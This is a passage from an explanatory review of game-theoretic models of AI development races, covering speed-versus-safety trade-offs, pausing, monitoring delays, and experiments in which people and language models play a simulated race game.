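In the earlier example of a budget split between speed and safety, the size of the prize made no difference to the best split, because losing and disaster counted as equally bad. To see why, let p be a competitor's chance of winning and s the chance that its technology is safe if it wins. A safe win is worth V, while losing and disaster both count as 0. The expected payoff is then

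V × p × s.

V multiplies the payoff from every split, so it doesn't affect which split is best for the competitor. The competitor should keep adding speed until 1% more would raise p by the same percentage as it lowers s.

If losing and disaster aren't equally bad, the competitor also cares about what happens when its rival wins, and the best split depends on how winning, losing and disaster compare.

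### A laggard's split between speed and safety

Take a laggard with a budget of 2 and a rival that puts 3 into speed, in a contest with r = 1. If the laggard puts a share z of its budget into speed, it wins with probability 2z/(2z + 3). Suppose its win is safe with probability 1 − 0.6z², so a technology built at full speed is safe only 40% of the time. The rival's win is safe 60% of the time. On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and disaster 0, let L be what a safe win by the rival is worth to the laggard. The laggard's payoff is

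[2z/(2z + 3)] × (1 − 0.6z²) + [3/(2z + 3)] × 0.6 × L.

With L = 0, losing is as bad as disaster, and the best z is about 0.66. At that point, 1% more speed would raise the chance of winning by 0.7% and lower the chance of safety by 0.7%. If the laggard put everything into speed, the last 1% of speed would raise its chance of winning by 0.6% and lower its chance of safety by 3%. The laggard would then have a 16% chance of a safe win, compared with 23% at the best split.

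| Value of losing to a safe rival (L) | Best share for speed | Chance of winning | Chance that a win is safe | Chance of disaster, whoever wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.43 | 22% | 89% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 27% | 81% | 34% |
| 0 | 0.66 | 30% | 74% | 36% |
| −1 | 0.81 | 35% | 61% | 40% |
| −2.7 or lower | 1 | 40% | 40% | 48% |

If L = −1, the laggard thinks losing is as far below disaster as a safe win is above it. Even then, it should keep a fifth of its budget for safety. It should spend its whole budget on speed only if L is about −2.7 or lower, meaning it thinks losing is far worse than disaster.

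The first row describes a laggard that doesn't care who wins as long as the technology is safe. It should still compete, because its own careful win would be safer than a win by the rival. If it quit, the chance of disaster would be 40%.

These results depend on how dangerous speed is and how decisive the contest is. If a technology built at full speed were unsafe less than about 23% of the time, instead of 60%, the laggard should go all in on speed even with L = 0. With the original danger and L = 0, it should do the same once r passes about 3.7, where a competitor with twice its rival's effort wins 93% of the time. Exactly how danger rises with speed matters less. If it rose in proportion to speed, instead of to its square, the best share would be 0.68.

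Someone can defend going all in on speed by arguing that speed adds little danger, that small advantages in speed decide the race, or that losing the race would be much worse than a disaster.

### How bad defeat is compared with disaster

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to his memoir, quoted in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). He later said he would stop the project if the risk were above about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could know such a number so exactly. The real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test released 2.5 times as much energy as its designers had calculated.

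Rendall and colleagues think officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials could accept that risk without thinking defeat worse than disaster. In the example with L = 0.5, the laggard puts defeat halfway between disaster and victory, yet accepts a 19% chance that its own win will be unsafe. Someone who accepts a large risk may therefore still have good reason to spend almost half the budget on safety.

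The example includes only the laggard's own losses from a disaster. A government that also cared about harm to other countries would go slower. Companies have the same problem, and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds.

### The first formal model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of this trade-off in AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. For each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and disaster is worth 0, where e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At e = 1, losing is as bad as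 disaster, the same as L = 0 in the example above.

When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by neglecting safety. When μ is small, taking risks matters more. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ/(e × n),

or full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. Five teams with full enmity choose only 0.2. In this version, teams drop safety entirely only if capability makes no difference at all.

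When every team knows every other team's capability, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the leader's win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the laggard. To draw level, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning that way would also be worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by competing harder. If the leader chose more safety than this, the laggard would take the extra risk and overtake it.

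Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace that rule with a logistic contest, so that a state with a lower score can win by luck. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage is more likely to settle them. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut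 safety to get ahead, and this second effect is larger in more decisive races.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. In the laggard example, going all in on speed requires an enmity of about 3.7. Their model therefore can't be used to test the view most favourable to racing, that losing would be worse than disaster.

Hostility also affects how a laggard reacts to falling further behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that if competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the model as showing that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high and less dangerous when it is low.

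### When the most reckless competitor sets the danger

A laggard's caution helps in the example because only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, every competitor deploys its own version, and the least restricted one determines the risk for all of them. A competitor with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it should loosen them until they match that rival's.

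Competition need not remove restrictions altogether. Whether anyone wants to loosen them further depends on the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding disaster falls when a competitor loosens its restrictions by 1%. Suppose the gap between disaster and losing is ten times the gap between losing and winning, and the danger rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. With two competitors and a contest exponent of 3, Polborn's formula gives a 7% chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium. At an exponent of 30, where a tiny advantage nearly always wins, the chance is 42%. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because no competitor can make the world safer by being careful alone.

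With five competitors instead of two, the figures fall to about 4% and 32%, since a small advantage is less likely to put one competitor ahead of all the others. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because it shifts resources from safety to speed. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually add danger.

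Polborn's version fits a laggard whose rivals will deploy dangerous systems whether or not they finish first. But it also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If going faster costs money, a competitor that values winning much less than its rivals may take less risk than they do.

### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that even an enormous danger won't stop a race. Two states compete to deploy AGI. If the technology is worth V, deployment costs I, a disaster costs D, and the technology is safe with probability π, then the state that deploys it first gets

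πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The other state gets nothing from a safe AGI and suffers just as much from an unsafe one, so its payoff is −(1 − π)D.

Suppose V = 100, I = 10, D = 200 and π = 0.6. Deploying first gives −30 and coming second gives −80, so each state wants to be first even though it expects to lose by deploying. If D rises to 2,000, the payoffs become −750 and −800. The difference is still 50 because the expected loss from disaster is the same in both payoffs.

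With π = 0.6, a state prefers going first whenever V is above 16.7. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 150, or above 1,350 if D is 2,000. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range because it makes racing more harmful without making states more willing to race.

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents this argument to policymakers and says that both sides "are compelled to race". The cancellation, however, depends on the assumption that the technology is equally safe whoever deploys it. If a state's own version is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, going first is better than coming second by

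π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂),

and D is back in the decision. Tan derives this formula for a state that believes its own version is safer. Such a state has an extra reason to go first, and the reason grows with D.

The danger can also deter a laggard from rushing, even though the same disaster would hit both sides. A laggard that has to cut safety work to get ahead may have a less safe version than its rival. By the same formula, if π₁ is 0.4 and π₂ is 0.6, the laggard in the example does worse by 10 if it goes first. With D at 2,000, it does worse by 370.

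Tan's comparison also assumes that the rival will deploy at once if the state doesn't. Suppose instead that waiting a year raises π from 0.6 to 0.8, and that the rival may or may not deploy now. With D = 200, deploying now gives −30. Waiting gives −80 if the rival deploys now, and 30 if it doesn't and the state then deploys alone. Waiting is better as long as the chance that the rival deploys now is below 55%. If D is 300, that threshold rises to 62%, so a larger disaster makes waiting more attractive.

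Tan recognizes this when he discusses monitoring. If a state can verify that its rival is far from able to deploy, it can ignore the pressure to go first and judge deployment on its merits. He treats a rival's acceleration as normal because his model begins with the race already under way. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives another reason to wait, since a firm can learn from its rivals' experiments if it survives them.

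*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a state whose rival has paused. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A state that builds it alone gains W if the technology is safe and loses D if it isn't, so it should stay paused if the chance of disaster is above

W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that has paused. In the example above, where V is 100 and D is 200, the threshold is about 33% and the chance of disaster is 40%. Each state should therefore hold back if the other does, which makes the example a stag hunt rather than a case where racing is always best.

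A race with a negative expected payoff also doesn't justify dropping safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms may race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, but the firms in their model can divide resources between speed and safety. Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's public policy school, explained in an article by the school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it competed, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

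### Pausing, racing and what lies between

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race. Without a disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner dominates. In a disaster, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. The risk of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers.

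The model has four kinds of outcome, which they call strategic worlds:

- **Safe Harmony.** Disaster is so costly that both states pause.
- **Trust.** Each state wants to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- **Preemption.** Both states race.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races.

In the Subversion world, the leader can be careful and still probably win, while the laggard has a good chance only if it takes more risk. Suppose a safe loss is worth 0 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. At the lowest level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, their formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6, both pause.

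With a smaller lead, where the leader would win only 73% of the time if both paused, both race for any C below about 2.8. Between 2.8 and 4.3 they are in the Trust world, and above 4.3 both pause. A leader with such a small advantage will pause while its rival races only if it thinks disaster would be very bad.

States in this model can either pause or race. Neither choice means quitting or going all in on speed, because a state that pauses can still win and one that races keeps most of its safety. Roussel and colleagues allow only these two choices because they think governments decide this way. They expect a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, to be best in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone". By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms choose any speed from a pause to a full race.

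A model with only two options overstates the risk a laggard should take in some cases and understates it in others. When the leader would win 88% of the time and both states can choose any safety level, the laggard's best choice at C = 3 is an 11% risk of disaster instead of 15%. At C = 5, the laggard would pause in the two-option model, but it does better by accepting a risk of about 4.5%. That raises its chance of winning from 12% to 18% and its payoff from 0.119 to 0.128, whereas racing at the fixed 15% risk would give it a payoff of only 0.038. In both cases, the leader's best response is still to pause. The laggard should avoid all risk only when C is above about 7.8.

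## Predicting how rivals respond to restraint

In the earlier example of two states that could each deploy AGI, waiting a year was better than deploying at once if the chance that the rival would deploy immediately was below 55%. Anyone who says that rivals will press on no matter what is putting that chance close to 100%, but some of the rivals say otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks don't commit anyone to anything, so a better test is whether a rival that cares only about its own profits would ever have a reason to slow down.

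### When each firm can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Development creates a shared hazard that depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep earning money from what they have built. Further development raises a firm's future profits but risks losing them all, so the firm should stop once the hazard rate exceeds the percentage rate at which progress raises those profits.

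Suppose progress raises a firm's profits by 5% a year through better products. If the firms are level and only one continues, it gains another 10% a year at first by taking customers from the other. The hazard rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. At year 15, the hazard rate reaches 15%, and a firm would no longer gain by continuing even if its rival had just stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that both firms stop by this point in every equilibrium. Each firm knows that if it stops then, the other will see this and stop too.

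Development also has a minimum length. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after about 8.2 years, since it would already have most of the customers. In every equilibrium, at least one firm continues for at least that long. The chance of a disaster before development ends is therefore between 29% and 68%.

A rival's response to restraint depends on when the other firm stops. If one firm stops at year 5, the other does best to continue until just after year 10. If one stops at year 10, the other should stop at about year 12.5 instead of continuing to year 15. In both cases the rival continues for a while, but it stops earlier than it would have if neither firm had shown restraint.

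### When the news arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm learn only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's own profits by 8% and lowers its rival's by 4%, the hazard rate of disaster is a constant 10% a year while either firm races, and the discount rate is 5%. If both firms stop now, each firm's future profits are worth 20 times its current annual profit. If both race until disaster strikes, those profits are worth 9.1 times its current annual profit. If one firm stops first, its future profits are worth 5.3 times its current annual profit if the rival never stops, but 17.6 times if the rival notices after a year on average and then stops too.

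The average delay at which stopping first is no better than racing is

(hazard − own gain + rival's loss) / (discount rate × own gain) = (0.10 − 0.08 + 0.04) / (0.05 × 0.08) = 15 years.

In this example, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if the detection delay is under 15 years, but a longer delay allows an equilibrium in which neither ever stops. Even with a shorter delay, each firm would prefer to stop second, so they may go too far, but the expected overshoot shrinks toward zero as detection gets faster. Because 15 years is so long, slow detection alone is a weak reason to expect an endless race. It is a stronger reason when firms are impatient, since the limit falls to 3.75 years at a discount rate of 20%.

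### When a rival might never stop

These results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. In the last part of the paper, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival isn't this type.

Firms can stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows, or both can stop on an expected date. Faster detection makes it safer to go first. But it also makes it cheaper to keep developing past the expected date until the other firm's stop is confirmed, and if both firms do this, neither stops. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the example above requires these levels of trust:

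| Average delay before a rival notices | Trust needed to stop first | Trust needed to stop on an expected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 years | 85% | 59% |
| 9 years | 70% | 63% |
| 6 years | 56% | 69% |
| 1 year | 31% | 91% |
| 1 month | 26% | 99% |

If trust is too low for the firms to stop either on an expected date or by one going first, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is high enough for stopping on an expected date but not for going first, they may stop immediately or race forever. If it is high enough for going first, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. With a one-year delay, the probability that they do is at most 20% when trust is 50%, and about 1% when trust is 80%.

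Better monitoring can therefore do harm before it does good. At 60% trust, the firms may stop if the delay is 12 years, never stop if it is 9 years, and can stop one after the other if it is 6 years. In practice the last two rows of the table probably matter most, because few people expect a large AI project to stay hidden for six years. In those rows, justifying an endless race requires believing that the chance the rival would never stop is around 70% or more. Ma Jihua's prediction that no company will actually slow down may be right, but it justifies an endless race only if it is made with that much confidence.

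The results also depend on the hazard ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger from existing technology persists, a high but steady hazard can't stop a race. Firms that already face a high hazard have less expected future profit to lose if it rises further. At a discount rate of 5%, a rise in the hazard from 1% to 2% a year lowers the value of all future profits by 14%, while a rise from 15% to 16% lowers it by only 5%.

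### When firms can slow down and speed up again

A firm that stops for good can no longer punish a rival that keeps going. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, so the risk continues during a pause until safety catches up.

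This example uses the same profits and discount rate as before and assumes that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race for a year instead of pacing, each gains an extra half-year of progress, which raises its profits by 2% after allowing for its rival's progress. Both therefore prefer pacing if the hazard above the safe level is more than 2% a year. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up the full 4% that the half-year of progress would have added to its profits, so it wants to slow down alone only if that excess hazard is more than 4% a year.

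| Hazard above the safe level | Possible outcomes | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | Racing | Pacing can't last |
| 2.1% a year | Racing or pacing | 1.7 years |
| 2.5% a year | Racing or pacing | 8.9 years |
| 3% a year | Racing or pacing | 20 years |
| 5% a year | Pacing | Any |

The claim that rivals press on regardless is correct in the first row. In the next three rows, the firms are in a stag hunt, so the claim can be self-fulfilling. In the last row it is false, because a leader would slow down even if it expected its rival to race.

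The third column shows how hidden capabilities weaken pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed delay before a firm deploys a new model. Until then, rivals can't see the firm's progress and the firm doesn't profit from it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before anyone can respond. Outside evaluators who report on a firm's internal models could shorten the delay before rivals see its progress. By these figures, a shorter delay matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

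Even at 5%, the firms don't pace from every starting point. At a hazard of 3%, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety research to catch up only if they are less than about 3.2 years of full-speed progress ahead of it. Safety research would need 6.4 years to cover that distance. If the wait were longer, both firms would rather race and accept the danger.

In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races to catch up while the leader holds back, and they pace together once they are level. A laggard's racing is therefore poor evidence that it will never slow down. It can even make the leader more willing to wait, because racing shortens the wait.

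In this model, the laggard always races, partly because development has no direct cost and the laggard's progress adds no danger while it remains behind. The model therefore can't show when a laggard should quit. Suppose a laggard earns 10 a year and is one year of progress behind a leader that has stopped. Catching up would raise its profits by about 0.8 a year, which is worth about 16 at a discount rate of 5%. If the extra year of development cost 20, the laggard should stay behind.

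### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

The economist Li Gan quantified the effects of restraint in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three identical laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a takeoff. When they race, each spends 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

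Restraint delays a laboratory less than one might expect. If it halves its research share from 50% to 25%, it arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the slower laboratory has more of it for the later stages. By Gan's contest formula, this 4.1-month delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to about 27%, if its rivals don't change their speed.

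But one laboratory acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. In this model, if it cuts its share to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the rivals had ignored the restraint, the chance would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

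Rivals could also respond by speeding up. When one laboratory slows down, each of the others is more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. However, with several competitors, extra speed can also become more effective as a laboratory's chance of winning gets closer to even. With N laboratories, the others respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three laboratories, and more than 15 times with five.

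Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. In the model it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. If the audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the laboratories would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%.

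These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% research share. How much speed affects the outcome of the contest is set in the model so that this share is an equilibrium. No setting makes it one if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the higher figure.

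A more important limit for predicting responses is that each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. It can't slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again if they don't follow. This kind of conditional restraint sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, so Gan's result applies to a fixed promise by one laboratory and may understate what a conditional promise could achieve.

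### Learning how close a rival is

Learning how capable a rival is differs from seeing that it has stopped, and in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the effect of learning this depends on the gap it reveals. If each state regards losing as no better than disaster and decisiveness is moderate (4 on their scale), two states that know they are level each choose a safety level of 50%, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If one state knows that it is ahead by as much as a state could gain by dropping safety entirely, it chooses full safety. The state that is behind chooses 32%, and the chance of disaster falls to 15%.

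In a more decisive race, at 10 on the same scale, the chance of disaster is 80% when the states are level and about 18% when the gap is the same as before. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers have to search widely for something that works.

Ignorance about a rival's progress can also keep a race going when that rival isn't a serious competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

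### Bargains that keep the laggard's threat alive

Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, why offering a laggard money to hold back may not work. Suppose racing would give the laggard a 20% chance at a prize of 100 for a cost of 12, an expected gain of 8. The leader offers 2 a year for five years, or 10 in total. But after a year without research, the laggard's chance has dropped to 10%, and racing is no longer worth the cost. The leader can then stop paying, leaving the laggard with only 2. A laggard that foresees this will refuse. Paying everything at once doesn't help either, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

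Sharing technology can solve this problem. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to credibly threaten to resume racing if the leader stops. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also contributed to this, and that some critics think civilian nuclear assistance spread weapons technology.

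The bargain works only for some gaps between the leader and the laggard. If small advances in AI bring little immediate benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to accept it if the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances are valuable and the stakes of coming first are high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Neither side needs perfect monitoring for the bargain to work.

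### Pausing from behind

A forum post, *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, proposes that the laggard should pause first. It argues that a laggard gives up nothing by pausing if it can't catch up, the leader won't slow down enough to be overtaken, a second-rate system would be useless to it, and it would rather lose than see an AI take over the world. If there is any chance that the leader will respond by slowing down, the pause makes everyone safer. The leader can slow down without risking its lead if it would notice the laggard resuming and could still stay ahead, even after an unexpected technical breakthrough.

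This reverses the order in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the leader slows down first and the laggard can then catch up. Here the laggard is assumed to have no chance of winning, and the proposal is quite sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40%, a pause by the leader would lower it to 20%, and a safe defeat is worth half as much to the laggard as a safe victory. A laggard with a 5% chance of winning should pause if the leader would follow more than 15% of the time. That threshold rises to 30% if the laggard has a 10% chance of winning, and to 60% if it has a 20% chance.

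If a safe defeat is worth only a fifth as much as victory, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning should keep racing even if the leader would certainly pause if it did. So a leader that wants its rivals to pause has a reason to make defeat less frightening. In May 2026, the post's author wrote that they mostly no longer agreed with the post, because AI progress might not be smooth enough for the plan to work and a short pause might not make AI safe.

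### What to check about a real rival

A rival must be able to see restraint before it can respond to it. Release dates are weak evidence of restraint, because a company that delays its releases may still be developing stronger models internally. Evaluators with access to the company could report that it is keeping to an agreed pace, ideally without revealing exactly how capable its models are. That information could prompt close rivals to speed up.

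How much a competitor could gain by cheating depends on how quickly its rival responds. Suppose the agreed pace is half of full speed. A competitor that secretly races for a year gains a six-month lead, which in a two-laboratory version of Gan's contest raises its chance of winning from 50% to 61%. If its rival then needs another six months to get back to full speed, the lead grows to nine months and the chance to 66%. A government or company can shorten its own delay in returning to full speed by keeping the staff and computing power it would need.

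Deciding whether to trust a rival requires estimating how likely it is to keep racing whatever others do. The best evidence is whether it has ever given up something valuable to keep a limit while others were keeping theirs. Its behaviour when nobody else was holding back is weak evidence, because even a rival that would gladly slow down if others did may race under those conditions.

A laggard that is too far behind can't punish a leader for breaking a bargain, while a leader that is barely ahead may lose its lead by slowing down. Rivals' willingness to follow a slowdown also depends on how far safety research lags behind AI capabilities. They have little reason to follow before the technology is dangerous, and a slowdown that comes when safety is many years behind may require them to wait longer than they are willing to.

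## Checking the models against experiments and industry records

Most of the models above assume competitors calculate correctly and ignore money they have already spent. Researchers have tested parts of these models using laboratory experiments, professional sport and industry records. None of the contests they studied combined an enormous prize with a danger to everyone, so how well each result applies to a race with both depends on what the contest left out.

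### People in an AI race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When the race ended, the player further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

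Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied, and only such a player, could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

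The best plan in this game often lies between the extremes. Against a rival that always chooses safe development, a player can expect these points:

| Maximum setback risk | Always safe | Unsafe once, then safe | Always unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.0 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 102 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 97 | 12 |

A single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step and adds little risk. If the rival always chooses unsafe development and the maximum risk is 90%, a player can do better by losing on purpose. Choosing safe development once and unsafe development after that leaves the player half a step behind, with about 17 points and no risk of a setback. Matching the rival in every round is worth 7 points.

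After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Copying the rival may have been good strategy. When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player who can only be always safe or always unsafe does best by matching the rival, as in a stag hunt. This result gives some support to models in which each side's restraint depends on the other's.

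The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 26% if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who often choose unsafe development also tend to get ahead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did this analysis after their original predictions had failed, and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

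A laggard in this game also has a reason to choose unsafe development even if it isn't trying to catch up. Unsafe development earns 1.4 points more in every round, and a loser can't suffer a setback, so a player who has given up on winning should choose it every time. Since players couldn't quit, the experiment can't show whether a laggard who made unsafe choices was still trying to win or had given up and was collecting the extra points. A shared hazard would weaken the incentive for players who had given up, because a disaster could then harm them even if they lost.

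### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe development was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time.

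The models were more extreme than people in that most kept to a narrow range of behaviour, cautious for some and reckless for others. Individual people covered nearly the whole range at every level of risk. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, all eleven appeared among people, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk.

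Only some models chose unsafe development noticeably more often when they were behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87% and 84%.

These results are a poor basis for predicting what governments or companies will do. Describing a language model's character in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Someone simulating a race can therefore get almost any level of recklessness by changing a sentence in the prompt. In the human data, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to behaviour in the race.

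A language model may also make a plausible series of moves without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison didn't take this test and may have done better.

### Overspending and sunk costs

A 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta found that people spent more than theory predicts in many laboratory contest experiments. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) reports a recent example, in which 180 students in Abu Dhabi each played 20 games for a prize of 20 dirhams, about $5. Each game was a two-player all-pay auction with two stages of spending, so the first stage could give one player a head start.

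In equilibrium, the two players' combined spending should average 20 dirhams. It actually averaged between 21.4 and 21.7, depending on what the players learned about each other after the first stage. Better information about a rival did not significantly change combined spending.

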